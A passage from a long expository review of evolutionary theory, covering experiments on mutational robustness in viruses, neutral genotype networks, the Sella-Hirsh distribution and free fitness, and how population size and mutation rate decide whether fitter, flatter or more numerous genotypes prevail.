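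Even a clear reversal could have had other explanations. The two viroids belong to different species and might differ in how much ultraviolet light damages them, or in how a damaged host affects them. The evidence that they differ in robustness also came from predicted folds rather than from the measured growth of mutants. For a direct demonstration, Sanjuán and colleagues required that the winner depend on the mutation rate and that the average effect of mutations be known for each competitor. They tried to meet both conditions with a virus.

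### Vesicular stomatitis virus

Vesicular stomatitis virus infects livestock and has an RNA genome of about 11,000 letters. Sanjuán and colleagues used two populations of the virus. The first came from an artificial DNA copy of the genome that had been pieced together from several isolates and had never passed through an animal or a cell culture. The second descended from a natural isolate and had a long laboratory history, including growth in human cancer cells. Their genomes differed at 54 positions.

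One virus from each population founded a new line, which grew for about 100 generations in hamster kidney cells. The first line's fitness rose by 54%, while the second's barely changed. Neither improved further over another 50 generations. Both had probably reached a fitness peak, so a new beneficial mutation was unlikely to distort the later competitions.

To see the shape of each peak, the team estimated the fitness of 1,000 individual viruses per population from the size of the holes they made in a layer of cells. The first population contained the fittest viruses but also many very unfit ones. The second clustered around intermediate values, and the variance of its log fitness was about a ninth as large. This uniformity suggests that mutations did little harm, rather than that there were few of them, because the second population carried about twice as many mutations per letter as the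 first in the two regions of the genome that the team sequenced.

The populations then competed directly. With no added mutagen (a substance that causes mutations), the robust population's fitness was about 11% below the fast one's. The team then added 5-fluorouracil, a drug that resembles a building block of RNA and causes copying errors. The robust population did steadily better as the dose rose, and it won above roughly 30 micrograms per millilitre. It also improved relative to the fast population as the dose of a second mutagen, 5-azacytidine, increased, though Sanjuán and colleagues name no dose at which the winner changed. They repeated the 5-fluorouracil test with four single viruses from each population and saw a noisier version of the same trend.

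They also simulated the competition with each virus multiplying at the rate measured for it beforehand. The fast population won the simulation, so the outcome under the drug depended on something other than those rates.

### Measuring the damage from mutations

To meet the second condition, knowing what mutations do to each competitor, Sanjuán and colleagues ran a mutation-accumulation experiment, which lets mutations build up with as little selection as possible. They started 24 lines from each population. Every day, for each line, they picked one hole in the cell layer at random and used its viruses to start the next round. Since the viruses in a hole usually descend from a single virus, each round put the line through a bottleneck of about one individual. Harmful mutations that selection would have removed from a large population could then persist by luck.

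After about 25 generations, the fast lines kept on average about 42% of their original fitness, and the robust lines about 84%.

Such a loss could come from a few severe mutations or from many mild ones. The variation in fitness between lines helps to distinguish these cases. Suppose each line acquires an average of U harmful mutations per generation, and each mutation lowers log fitness by a small amount s. After t generations, the average loss is about Uts and the variance between lines is about Uts², so dividing the variance by the average loss gives s. This is the Bateman-Mukai method, and the team used a version that allows for mutations with unequal effects.

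| | Fast population | Robust population |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful mutations per genome per generation | 0.062 | 0.112 |
| Average loss of fitness per harmful mutation | 0.443 | 0.061 |

A fast line acquired about 1.5 harmful mutations over the experiment, each of which reduced its fitness by 44%. A robust line acquired about 2.7, each of which reduced its fitness by 6%. The number of mutations did not differ statistically significantly, but their effects did (p = 0.003).

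These estimates depend on assumptions about how much mutations vary in severity. Sanjuán and colleagues calculated that, in the most extreme case, the true fitness loss in the robust population could be 2.6 times the estimate, or about 16%, which is still far below 44%. A second statistical method, which would have estimated the distribution of effects from the data, did not give a stable answer.

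The virus's robustness therefore differs from that of the digital organisms. In Avida, fewer mutants of flat genotypes survived with damage, and more were either unharmed or dead. In the virus, harmful mutations seem to have been about equally common in both populations, but much milder in the robust one.

Sanjuán and colleagues take their result to contradict a formula by Kimura and Maruyama. In the formula, harmful mutations reduce the long-run average fitness of a large asexual population by a factor that depends on how often they occur, not on how severe they are. Milder mutations do less harm, but their carriers survive longer and accumulate, and the two effects cancel out. By this formula, the robust population should have gained nothing from its milder mutations.

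Alternatively, the competitions may have ended before the formula applied, because it describes a population in which mutation and selection have come into balance. The competitions began just as the mutation rate jumped and lasted at most 49 hours, probably fewer than ten generations. In that time, a population whose new mutants still grow well has a clear advantage, even if accumulated mutations would harm it later. The experiment shows that the robust population coped better with a sudden burst of mutations, but a longer competition would be needed to show that it would also prevail after hundreds of generations under the drug.

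### How far does one pair of viruses go?

Novella (2014), in *Measuring Genetic Robustness in Vesicular Stomatitis Virus*, warns that a virus may survive a mutagenic drug because it copies its genome more accurately rather than because it is more robust, and recommends counting mutations as a check. Sanjuán and colleagues counted them after three rounds of growth at the highest dose of 5-fluorouracil. Mutation frequency had risen about fivefold in the fast population and threefold in the robust one, but the robust population still carried more mutations.

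This check is helpful but not conclusive. Sequencing counts the mutations that remain in living lineages, and a robust population keeps more of those it receives, so it could show more mutations even if it had received somewhat fewer. The robust virus might also grow better in cells that the drug has weakened. Neither possibility explains why the mutation-accumulation lines lost fitness at different rates without any drug. That experiment is the strongest evidence that the two populations differed in robustness, although other differences may have contributed to the reversal.

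A larger limitation is that the experiment compared only two populations. Sanjuán and colleagues ran 12 competitions at each dose, which made the comparison precise, but every competition used the same pair. The populations had different histories, and the team could not say which of the 54 genetic differences made one of them robust. The robust population also had not evolved under a higher mutation rate, unlike the flat organisms in Avida. The experiment therefore tested whether existing robustness can decide a competition, but not whether a high mutation rate would have produced that robustness or whether a population must first cross to a flatter peak by chance.

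### Can robustness save a virus from a mutagen?

Some antiviral drugs work partly by raising the mutation rate, and researchers hope to drive viruses extinct this way, a strategy called lethal mutagenesis. Sanjuán and colleagues pointed out that viruses might resist it by becoming more robust. In *Mutational robustness of an RNA virus influences sensitivity to lethal mutagenesis*, Graci, Gnädig and colleagues found that coxsackievirus B3 was less robust than the related poliovirus and more sensitive to mutagens. The size of the viral population also affected this sensitivity. The result links robustness to survival under a mutagen, but the two viruses did not compete with each other.

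Another study, on lymphocytic choriomeningitis virus, concluded that lethal mutagenesis does not lead to greater robustness. O'Dea, Keller and Wilke (2010), in *Does Mutational Robustness Inhibit Extinction by Lethal Mutagenesis in Viral Populations?*, argued that this finding and the reversal in vesicular stomatitis virus are consistent with one simple model. In it, every mutation is either harmless or lethal. Let R be the number of offspring that the best genotype would leave without mutation, counting only those that infect a new cell, and let p be the share of mutations that are lethal. A large population shrinks towards extinction when the number of mutations per genome exceeds

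ln(R) / p

For example, with R = 10 and p = 0.6, the limit is about 3.8 mutations per genome. If the virus became more robust, so that p fell to 0.5, the limit would rise to about 4.6, but a somewhat higher dose of the drug would cancel the benefit.

A virus under treatment also has little time to become more robust. O'Dea and colleagues calculated that if a more robust region of the landscape lies behind a barrier of unlikely mutations, the expected time to reach it grows exponentially with the barrier's size. A small barrier hardly matters, since the population would probably have crossed it already, and a large one would take too long to cross. Simulations of RNA molecules matched these calculations. Evolving robustness affected survival only when the initial population was small and the mutation rate was only slightly above the level at which extinction becomes possible.

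Robustness can therefore determine which of two viruses grows faster under a mutagen without preventing either from dying out. The two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus already differed in robustness before treatment, whereas a fragile population would have to become more robust during it.

Evidence from patients is harder to interpret. Gregori, Colomer-Castell and colleagues (2024), in *In-Host Flat-like Quasispecies*, sequenced viruses from 11 people. Two had chronic hepatitis E that had persisted despite repeated treatment with ribavirin, a drug that causes mutations. Their viral populations consisted of very many rare variants, with no dominant sequence. Many of the differences between variants left the encoded protein unchanged. Viral populations from eight people with acute respiratory infections typically had one dominant sequence. The eleventh person, who had chronic hepatitis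 C, fell in between, with a main sequence of low to moderate frequency.

Gregori and colleagues call the hepatitis E populations "flat-like" and suggest that this structure helps them evade treatment. Here "flat" describes how evenly the population is divided among variants, not how well a genome tolerates new mutations. A long infection gives a virus more time to diversify, so the contrast with short respiratory infections could reflect the length of the infection as well as the drug. The study also did not test a flat population in competition with a faster-replicating one. In an earlier case that Gregori and colleagues cite, a hepatitis E population became flatter during ribavirin treatment while its fitness increased, whereas survival of the flattest would predict that a slower replicator succeeds.

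### Natural mutation rates

Without a mutagen, the faster competitor won in both the viroid and the virus experiment, so neither shows survival of the flattest at a natural mutation rate. But they suggest that the extra mutation required can be modest. Comas and colleagues used an estimate of 1.07 mutations per genome for vesicular stomatitis virus, but more recent measurements of about one error per 100,000 letters imply roughly 0.1. Even the highest dose of 5-fluorouracil raised mutation frequencies only three- to fivefold. If the mutation rate rose by a similar factor, the robust virus won at well under one mutation per genome, far below the average critical rate of 2 in Avida.

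There are also signs that natural conditions can select for robustness. *Evolution of Mutational Robustness in an RNA Virus* (Montville, Froissart and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment with φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. When several viruses infect one cell, a working protein from one can make up for a broken protein in another, so mutations do less harm and robustness should matter less. The researchers let populations evolve with frequent or rare co-infection, then forced mutations to accumulate. The populations with frequent co-infection had become less robust. This supports the idea that selection maintains robustness when viruses cannot compensate for one another's mutations, even without an added mutagen, but it does not show a slow strain displacing a fast one.

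The trade-off between fitness and robustness that the effect requires also seems to exist outside computer simulations. *Adaptation of turnip mosaic potyvirus to a specific niche* compared two strains of a plant virus. The strain that was well adapted to its host was highly sensitive to random mutations, while the less adapted strain tolerated them better. Milo Johnson and colleagues inserted hundreds of mutations into yeast strains and reported in *Science* in 2019 that fitter strains were less robust and that many of the mutations did more harm in faster-growing strains. If faster-growing strains are usually less robust, selection for speed will make populations more fragile as long as mutation is rare.

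How much this matters in nature depends on how close the competitors are in speed. At 0.1 mutations per genome, the two-strain formula predicts that a robust strain can overcome a speed disadvantage of about 2% if the share of its mutations that are lethal is 20 percentage points lower. It could not overcome the disadvantage of about 11% in the vesicular stomatitis experiment. At natural mutation rates, flatness could therefore determine which strain wins when their speeds are nearly equal, but such small differences are hard to measure in a growth experiment. Sanjuán and colleagues suggest that larger effects might occur where something raises a virus's mutation rate, such as an antiviral drug or the host's own defences. Some host cells produce enzymes that mutate viral genomes.

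## How do populations become robust when every surviving genotype is equally fit?

In survival of the flattest, a robust strain has to make up for slower replication. If all viable genotypes replicate at the same rate, robust genotypes have no such disadvantage, and even a small difference in robustness can affect which genotypes become common. A large population that mutates often then becomes more robust than a random sample of viable genotypes, while a very small population does not.

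### Neutral genotype networks

We can draw a neutral genotype network by making each equally fit genotype a point and connecting any two that differ by a single mutation. In 1970 John Maynard Smith illustrated the idea with a word game that turns WORD into GENE one letter at a time, through WORE, GORE and GONE. Every intermediate is a meaningful word, just as every intermediate in neutral evolution must be a working genotype.

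In a neutral genotype network, each genotype is linked to its neutral neighbours, and the more it has, the flatter it is. The number of neighbours usually varies across the network, so a population's robustness depends on where its members are in it.

### The eigenvector theorem

Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen (1999), in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, worked out where a large population settles. In their model, all genotypes on the neutral genotype network replicate equally fast. All others replicate so slowly that we can neglect the few mutants that return to the network. Each copy mutates at one position with probability μ. Altenberg (2015), in *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, also credits Erich Bornberg-Bauer and Hue Sun Chan, who described the same effect in 1999.

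Let K be the number of possible single mutations of a genotype, and let pₛ be the share of the viable population that has genotype s. After one round of copying, the relative amount of s is

(1 − μ) pₛ + (μ/K) × (sum of pₜ over the neutral neighbours t of s)

The first term counts exact copies and the second counts mutants arriving from neighbouring genotypes. Once the population has settled, copying must change every genotype's amount by the same factor, or the shares would still be shifting. The first term is already proportional to pₛ, so the sum must be too:

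sum of pₜ over the neutral neighbours of s = λ pₛ

with the same number λ for every genotype. In matrix form this is Gp = λp, where G is the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 everywhere else. The shares therefore form an eigenvector of G. By a theorem of Perron and Frobenius, a connected network has only one eigenvector (up to scale) whose entries are all positive, and it belongs to the largest eigenvalue. The population settles on that one.

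Summing the equation over all genotypes gives λ on the right, because the shares sum to one. On the left, each pₜ appears once for every neutral neighbour of t, so the total is the population's average number of neutral neighbours. This average therefore equals λ, the largest eigenvalue of G. It doesn't depend on the mutation rate or the replication rate, which affect only how quickly the population settles.

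The result is a special case of the quasispecies equation. The viable share of offspring is 1 − μ(1 − λ/K), so a population with a larger λ loses fewer offspring to mutation, even though its members copy themselves no faster.

### A hub with four leaves

Suppose a neutral network of genotypes has one hub and four leaves, each leaf is linked only to the hub, and every genotype has ten possible single mutations. Four of the hub's mutations are neutral and six are lethal, while each leaf has one neutral mutation and nine lethal ones.

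Van Nimwegen and colleagues compare a population with two random walkers. The "blind ant" picks any of the ten mutations at random and stays where it is if the mutation is lethal. The "myopic ant" picks only among neutral mutations, so it moves at every step. Their formulas give these values for the star:

| | Share at the hub | Average number of neutral neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Blind ant | 1/5 | 1.6 |
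| Large population | 1/3 | 2 |
| Myopic ant | 1/2 | 2.5 |

The blind ant leaves the hub with probability 4/10 per step, so it stays there for 2.5 steps on average. It leaves a leaf with probability 1/10, so it stays there for 10 steps on average. Since it alternates between the hub and a leaf, it spends 2.5 out of every 12.5 steps at the hub, the same share as at each leaf. Leaves are harder to reach than the hub but also harder to leave, and the two effects cancel. In the long run, the blind ant spends equal time at every genotype on any neutral genotype network.

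The myopic ant also alternates between the hub and a leaf, but it moves at every step, so it spends half its time at the hub.

A lethal mutation removes an individual from the population, and the offspring of any survivor can take its place. Suppose half of all copies mutate and the five genotypes start out equally common. The hub loses 30% of its copies to lethal mutations, and each leaf loses 45%. When the survivors refill the population, the hub's share rises from 20% to 24%. It keeps rising until it reaches a third, then stops because the hub's surviving mutants are leaves and replenish the leaf population.

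The three averages differ because a lethal mutation has a different effect in each case. The blind ant stays where it is for a step, while the myopic ant never encounters a lethal mutation. In a population, the death makes room for the offspring of better-connected genotypes.

### RNA folding

Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated RNA molecules 18 letters long. Molecules that folded into a target shape replicated about once per unit of time, and all others replicated ten thousand times more slowly. The population evolved on the same set of 51,028 sequences for which Wilke later calculated fixation probabilities. Each sequence has 54 possible single mutations, of which 1 to 24 are neutral. The average number of neutral mutations over all the sequences is 12.0, and the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix is 15.7.

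Populations of 10,000 converged to an average of about 15.7 neutral neighbours, as predicted, whether they started from a sequence with 5 neutral neighbours or from one with 24. The average was 31% higher than it would have been if the population had spread evenly over the sequences. Populations that started from the most robust sequence became less robust, because mutation continually produced descendants with fewer neutral neighbours. Robustness therefore settles below its maximum, at the level where selection for it balances the spreading effect of mutation.

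In this case the population's average was also higher than the myopic ant's, which is the plain average plus the variance divided by the plain average, or about 13.0 for these sequences. Both ants' averages depend only on how many neighbours each genotype has. The largest eigenvalue also depends on which genotypes are connected, and is higher when well-connected genotypes are linked to one another.

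### Why the number of neighbours is not enough

A genotype's share of the settled population is its eigenvector centrality, which gives more weight to links with well-connected genotypes than to links with poorly connected ones. Google's PageRank algorithm uses a variant of this measure to rank web pages.

Smerlak (2021), in *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk*, applied the theorem to Maynard Smith's word game, using a connected group of 2,268 four-letter English words. SAYS and SEED each have 21 neutral neighbours, but SAYS is 10,000 times as common in the settled population. A core of 420 words makes up 90% of that population.

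This crowding can make a larger population worse at exploring. Smerlak simulated populations that had to get from OPUS to ARTS through the sparse outer part of the group. Over 10,000 generations, with one copy in ten mutating, a population of 100 was more likely to reach ARTS than a population of 1,000. The larger population usually became trapped in the core, because better-connected words displaced any that were on the way to ARTS.

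Sella and Bergman (2025), in *Robustness revisited*, draw the same distinction between centrality and robustness, though the two are correlated. They find that when mutation is frequent relative to recombination (the exchange of genetic material between individuals), it typically drives populations whose members carry one copy of each gene towards high centrality.

Some neutral genotype networks have no region that is more robust than the rest. If every genotype has the same number of neutral neighbours, the blind ant, the myopic ant and the population all have the same average number of them. *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* describes a nearly uniform case, in which the genotype space is very large and a fixed fraction of the possible links, chosen at random, is present. Populations there gain no significant extra robustness, but they do if the links are sparse. Altenberg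 shows that the effect also disappears under "house of cards" mutation, where a mutant is a random draw unrelated to its parent. Every parent then has the same chance of producing a working mutant, so a lineage cannot inherit robustness.

The size of a neutral network also limits how robust a population on it can become. In *Eigenvalues of neutral networks*, Reeves, Farr and colleagues (2016) studied the most robust small neutral networks of genotypes with a two-letter alphabet and proved that a network's largest eigenvalue is at most the logarithm of its number of genotypes. With the logarithm to base 2, an average of ten neutral neighbours requires at least 1,024 genotypes.

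### Population size times mutation rate

The theorem assumes an infinite population. A finite population shows the effect only if the average number of new mutants per generation is well above one. This average is the population size multiplied by the mutation rate per genome.

If the product is far below one, the population almost always consists of a single genotype. Occasionally a mutant appears. If the mutation is harmful, the mutant dies out and the population stays where it was. If it is neutral, the mutant either disappears by chance or takes over the population. The population therefore moves like the blind ant. Selection still removes harmful mutants, but it cannot favour robust genotypes over fragile ones because the two are rarely present together.

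Smerlak describes small populations as following a "simple random walk" and defines it with the myopic ant's formula. But a small population stays at its current genotype when a mutation is lethal, so the right model is the blind ant, which gives an average of 1.6 neutral neighbours on the star rather than 2.5.

In the RNA simulations, van Nimwegen and colleagues varied population size from 20 to 10,000 and used three mutation rates. The average number of neutral neighbours depended only on the product of population size and mutation rate. It stayed near 12.0 when the product was below one, rose gradually above that, and levelled off at 15.7 when the product reached about 500. By a rough calculation, selection can act on a single extra neutral neighbour only when the product exceeds about 54. One extra neutral neighbour out of 54 saves a genotype only μ/54 of its offspring per generation,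 where μ is the mutation rate, and genetic drift outweighs advantages smaller than about one divided by the population size. Selection can act on larger differences in robustness when the product is lower.

Forster, Adami and Wilke, in *Quasispecies can exist under neutral drift at finite population sizes*, found that a product of about 30 was enough for selection to have a clear effect. They simulated RNA molecules 75 letters long, whose neutral genotype networks contain at least a trillion sequences on average. A run could visit at most 50 million sequences, so the population could never settle into the distribution the theorem describes. Even so, after an initial adjustment, average fitness rose in a distinct step in more than 80% of runs with 1,000 individuals. All viable sequences had the same fitness, so a rise meant fewer offspring were dying from mutations. The most common letter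 at each position kept changing throughout, so drift and selection for robustness acted at the same time.

The condition also holds when individuals exchange genetic material, according to *The Effect of Recombination on the Neutral Evolution of Genetic Robustness* (2008).

### An enzyme in large and small populations

In *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007) tested the prediction with the enzyme cytochrome P450. They put an average of 1.4 random mutations into each copy of its gene and had bacteria produce the mutant enzymes. A mutant counted as functional if it had at least 75% of the original enzyme's total activity on a test compound. Activity above that level brought no further advantage.

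The researchers evolved one large population for 15 generations, testing 435 mutants in each generation. All the functional mutants contributed equally to the next generation. The researchers also evolved 22 populations, each consisting of a single sequence, for 25 generations. In each of these populations, they tested one mutant per generation and kept the previous sequence if the mutant failed. Keeping the previous sequence was essential, because if they had drawn mutants until one worked, each population would have behaved like the myopic ant.

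At the end, 50 ± 2% of new mutants from the large population were functional, compared with 39 ± 2% from the small populations. For the starting enzyme, the figure was 48%, so most of the difference came from the small populations losing robustness. This fits the theory, which predicts the level of robustness each kind of population settles at, whatever its starting point. The starting enzyme came from 16 generations of evolution in a population of 174 sequences, so it was probably already more robust than a typical functional sequence.

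From these measurements, Bloom and colleagues estimated that 35% of single mutations are neutral on average across the enzyme's whole neutral genotype network, compared with 51% in a large, settled population. The 51% figure agrees with the formula from the two-strain model. If 49% of mutations are harmful and each copy carries an average of 1.4 mutations, the formula gives the share of copies that remain functional as exp(−0.49 × 1.4), or 50%.

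The enzymes from the large population were more robust to mutations because they were more stable. They withstood more heat and higher concentrations of urea, which unfolds proteins. Most mutations that damage a protein make it less stable, so a protein that is more stable than it needs to be can accumulate more of them before it stops folding. The extra stability did not help an enzyme pass the activity test, but it protected the enzyme's descendants from the effects of later mutations.

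The main weakness is that the experiment had only one large population. Bloom and colleagues argue that a population of this size should evolve almost predictably, and its robustness fluctuated little compared with the final gap. But their significance test compares samples of mutants, so it doesn't measure how much a second large population would have differed from the first.

Bloom and colleagues cite estimates that population size times the mutation rate of a typical protein is 10 to 100 in bacteria. They expect it to be much higher in many viruses, but too low for the effect in humans and other multicellular organisms. Surviving variants of a natural protein are also rarely exactly equal in fitness. *Systematic Mapping of Protein Mutational Space by Prolonged Drift*, which followed a bacterial enzyme through 17 rounds of mutation and selection, found that seemingly neutral mutations were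 often harmful.

When fitness varies, a larger population may even end up with a smaller share of neutral mutations. LaBar and Adami (2017), in *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, evolved digital organisms in Avida. A median of 40% of mutations were neutral in genotypes from populations of 100, compared with 26% in those from populations of 10,000. In the small populations, drift kept undoing fitness gains that depended on many small improvements, so these populations ended up on fitness peaks where slightly harmful mutations were rare.

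## When does evolution settle on the most numerous genotypes instead of the fittest?

On a neutral genotype network, a population that rarely mutates spends equal time at every genotype in the long run. If fitness varies, the population spends more time at each fit genotype than at each unfit one. But unfit genotypes usually outnumber fit ones, so a small population can still spend more of its time at unfit genotypes overall.

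### How a population moves between genotypes

If each mutant dies out or takes over before the next one appears, we can treat the population as a single point that occasionally jumps to a neighbouring genotype. The rate of each jump is the rate at which the mutant appears times its chance of taking over.

The Moran model, a standard model of genetic drift, gives a simple formula for this chance. It has a fixed number of individuals, N. At each step, one individual makes a copy of itself, and the copy replaces an individual picked at random. Fitter individuals are more likely to be the ones that reproduce. A single mutant whose fitness is r times that of everyone else takes over with probability

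(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ)

A neutral mutant takes over a population of N individuals with probability 1/N, or 1% of the time in a population of 100. In that population, a mutant that is 1% fitter takes over 1.6% of the time, and one that is 1% less fit takes over 0.6% of the time. In a population of 10,000, the less fit mutant has practically no chance.

### The Sella-Hirsh distribution

Suppose that mutation between two neighbouring genotypes, i and j, is equally likely in both directions. The chance that j replaces i, divided by the chance that i replaces j, then simplifies to (fⱼ/fᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹, where f is fitness and N is the population size. With 100 individuals and j 1% fitter than i, the ratio is 1.01⁹⁹, or about 2.7. For jumps in the two directions to balance, the population must spend about 2.7 times as long at the fitter genotype.

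Applying this to every pair of neighbours gives the long-run distribution that Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, derived:

P(i) = fᵢ^ν / Z, with ν = N − 1

Z is the sum of f^ν over all genotypes, which makes the probabilities add up to one. P(i) is the fraction of time that one population spends at genotype i over a very long history. It is also the fraction of many independent populations that would be at genotype i at one moment.

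The exponent ν depends on how the population reproduces. In the Wright-Fisher model, a new generation replaces all N individuals at once, and each new individual gets a parent at random, with fitter parents more likely to be chosen. Manhart, Haldane and Morozov (2012), in *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions*, calculated that ν is very nearly 2(N − 1) in this model for organisms with one copy of each gene. For fitness ratios between about 0.1 and 10, the error in the exponent is at most 5%.

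Since f^ν equals exp(ν ln f), this is a Boltzmann distribution. In physics, a system at temperature T is in a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is a constant. Here minus log fitness replaces energy, and ν, which is roughly the population size or twice that, replaces 1/kT. A small population therefore behaves like a hot system, which random fluctuations often move out of its low-energy states, and a large one like a cold system. The Bayesian posterior has the same form, with the amount of data in place of population size.

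*Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* objects to equating population size with inverse temperature because the probabilities depend only on the product of population size and a second factor, which we can set to one only if the environment stays the same. The objection does not affect calculations on a fixed fitness landscape. The paper also likens the model to an ideal gas, on the grounds that the model ignores epistasis. That criticism seems mistaken, because the derivation assigns a fitness to each whole genotype and assumes nothing about how mutations combine.

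### When the formula holds

The derivation assumes that, for any two genotypes, populations jump from one to the other as often as they jump back. This condition is called detailed balance or reversibility, and stable proportions alone don't guarantee it. Populations could circulate from A to B to C and back to A, with as many arriving at each genotype as leaving it. Their history would then look different in reverse.

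Manhart and colleagues proved that if mutation alone is reversible, evolution with selection is reversible if and only if the ratio of takeover chances is a power of the fitness ratio. Reversibility requires the ratio for going from A to C to equal the ratio for A to B times the ratio for B to C, and only a power has this property. The result also holds when mutation is more likely in one direction than the other, but f^ν is then multiplied by the probability that the genotype would have under mutation alone.

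Reversibility also implies that, at the steady state, harmful mutations take over as often as beneficial ones, because every step up in fitness has a matching step down. We could look for this balance in real genomes. Sella and Hirsh note that it contradicts a basic tenet of the nearly neutral theory of molecular evolution, which held that most mutations that take over are slightly harmful.

Real populations can violate reversibility, for example when recombination or migration is about as strong as selection, or when a type's fitness depends on how common it is (de Vladar and Barton, 2011, *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*). The steady state also takes a long time to reach. *Biophysical Fitness Landscapes for Transcription Factor Binding Sites* (Haldane, Manhart and Morozov, 2013) puts the time at roughly one divided by the mutation rate per letter, which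 for yeast is about 5 billion generations, or 2 million years.

Haldane and colleagues nevertheless found the formula useful for yeast, whose estimated population size is just about small enough for short stretches of DNA to meet the rare-mutation condition. They studied the sites where 12 proteins attach to DNA to switch genes on or off. They compared how often each binding strength occurs in the genome with how often it would occur under mutation alone, then solved the formula for fitness. The resulting fitness curves broadly matched a simple physical model of binding. This supports the formula only indirectly, because nobody measured the sites' fitness independently.

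### Free fitness

In *Free fitness that always increases in evolution* (1988), Yoh Iwasa introduced a quantity that combines fitness with the number of available states. For the model above, with unbiased mutation, it is

free fitness = Σ pᵢ ln fᵢ + S/ν, where S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the population is at genotype i at a given time. The first term is the average log fitness. The second contains the entropy S, which is high when the probability is spread over many genotypes. Dividing by ν makes entropy important in small populations and negligible in large ones.

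If we substitute the Sella-Hirsh distribution P into this definition, it becomes

free fitness = (ln Z − D)/ν, where D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/Pᵢ)

D measures how far the current probabilities, p, are from their long-run values, P. It is never negative, and it cannot grow in any process whose next step depends only on its present state. Free fitness therefore rises until p equals P. Average fitness can fall along the way, for example if all the populations start at the fittest genotype and then spread out. Free fitness describes the probabilities, so a single population can always move to a worse genotype by chance, even while free fitness rises.

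Iwasa's result covers many other models, although log fitness may have to be replaced by a quantity with a less obvious biological meaning. Barton and Coe (2009), in *On the application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, studied populations that contain several variants of a gene at once. They added a term for mutation, which pushes the frequencies of the variants towards particular values just as selection does. They distinguished two entropies, one measuring how far the frequencies depart from what drift alone would produce and the other how many combinations of frequencies give the same observed traits. Populations tend towards traits that many combinations can produce, even if this leaves them well below the fitness peak.

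*A general approximation for the dynamics of quantitative traits* (Boďová, Tkačik and Barton, 2016) extended the approach to changing conditions. The approximation assumes that at each moment the population has the highest entropy compatible with its current average traits, and it stayed accurate even when selection and mutation changed rapidly.

### A hundred genotypes against ten thousand

Suppose 100 genotypes produce one phenotype, which has fitness 1.01, and 10,000 genotypes produce another, which has fitness 1.00. Mutation links all of them, directly or through intermediates, and is equally likely in both directions. By the Sella-Hirsh formula, the long-run odds in favour of the more numerous phenotype are

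10,000 / (100 × 1.01^ν)

The odds are even when 1.01^ν = 100, which gives ν = ln(100)/ln(1.01), or about 463. This corresponds to a population of about 232 in the Wright-Fisher model, where ν = 2(N − 1), and about 464 in the Moran model.

| Population size (Wright-Fisher) | Probability of the fitter phenotype | Probability of the more numerous phenotype |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 99% |
| 100 | 7% | 93% |
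| 232 | 50% | 50% |
| 500 | 99.5% | 0.5% |

Free fitness gives the same answer. Once a population has spread evenly over a phenotype's genotypes, its free fitness is the phenotype's log fitness plus the log of the number of genotypes divided by ν. With 100 individuals, this is about 0.033 for the fitter phenotype and 0.047 for the one with more genotypes. At this population size, the population still spends seven times as long at each of the fitter genotypes as at each of the others, so the less fit phenotype wins only because it has so many more genotypes.

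The formula uses the logarithm of the number of genotypes, so in a moderately large population a small fitness advantage can outweigh an enormous difference in that number. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* cites an estimate that, for RNA molecules 100 letters long, the most common folded shape has over 10⁵⁰ times as many sequences as the rarest. By the formula, a 1% fitness advantage would outweigh a factor of 10⁵⁰ in any population above about 5,800. But this applies only at the steady state, and a population could take a very long time to find such a rare shape.

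### Why this is not survival of the flattest

In survival of the flattest, a fast-replicating strain loses because too many of its offspring carry damaging mutations. The Sella-Hirsh formula has no term for this effect. If each of the 10,000 genotypes had two neutral neighbours instead of twenty, they would be far less robust, but the probabilities in the table would stay the same as long as mutation could still reach all of them.

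The two effects also respond differently to mutation rate and population size. When mutations are rare, doubling their rate makes the population jump between genotypes twice as often but doesn't change the long-run probability of finding it at each one. In survival of the flattest, raising the mutation rate can change which genotypes win. Survival of the flattest also persists in an infinite population, whereas the advantage of numerous genotypes disappears as the population grows.

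The effects of genotype number and robustness are hard to tell apart in practice, because phenotypes with many genotypes are usually also more robust. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, describe free fitness as a theoretical foundation for survival of the flattest. That description may fit broader versions of free fitness that include frequent mutation, but it does not fit the rare-mutation version, in which robustness does not affect the outcome.

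### The arrival of the frequent

Schaper and Louis identified another way for numerous genotypes to win, which does not require a steady state. Selection can favour a phenotype only after mutation has produced it, and a phenotype with many genotypes usually appears sooner. For a large, diverse population, they calculated the median time until a new phenotype appears as

T = ln 2 / (N L μ φ)

N is the population size, L the length of the genome, μ the mutation rate per letter and φ the probability that a mutation of the current phenotype produces the new one. As a first approximation, φ is the new phenotype's share of all genotypes, so a phenotype with a thousandth as many genotypes takes a thousand times as long to find. When mutation is rare, the formula changes, but the time T to find the phenotype is still inversely proportional to φ.

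The researchers tested this on RNA molecules 20 letters long. They started with a shape that over 460 million sequences produce, and from which single mutations can reach 8,638 other shapes. A population of 100 evolved for 2 billion generations without leaving the original shape, and the researchers recorded which other shapes appeared among its mutants. By the end, 3,705 of them had still not appeared. The discovery times varied over many orders of magnitude and followed φ closely, though the shapes appeared more slowly than in a model that assigns shapes to sequences at random. Neighbouring RNA sequences tend to have similar mutants, so the population had to move further through the possible sequences to find new shapes.

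In another simulation, two shapes were both fitter than the starting one, and no single mutation led from either to the other. The more frequent shape was much more likely to take over, even when the rarer one was much fitter. For example, suppose the frequent shape appears 100 times as often but has a fitness advantage of only 1%, while the rare one has an advantage of 10%. By the fixation formula, each mutant of the rare shape is about nine times as likely to take over in a large population, but the frequent shape still takes over first about 92% of the time.

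In the simulations, the common shape's lead could be even larger, because a population that stays at one genotype for a long time keeps producing the same mutants. At high mutation rates, the population found the rare shape regularly. But when that shape's fitness advantage was small, its fragility made it less likely to take over, an effect known as survival of the flattest. The same landscape can show both effects at different mutation rates.

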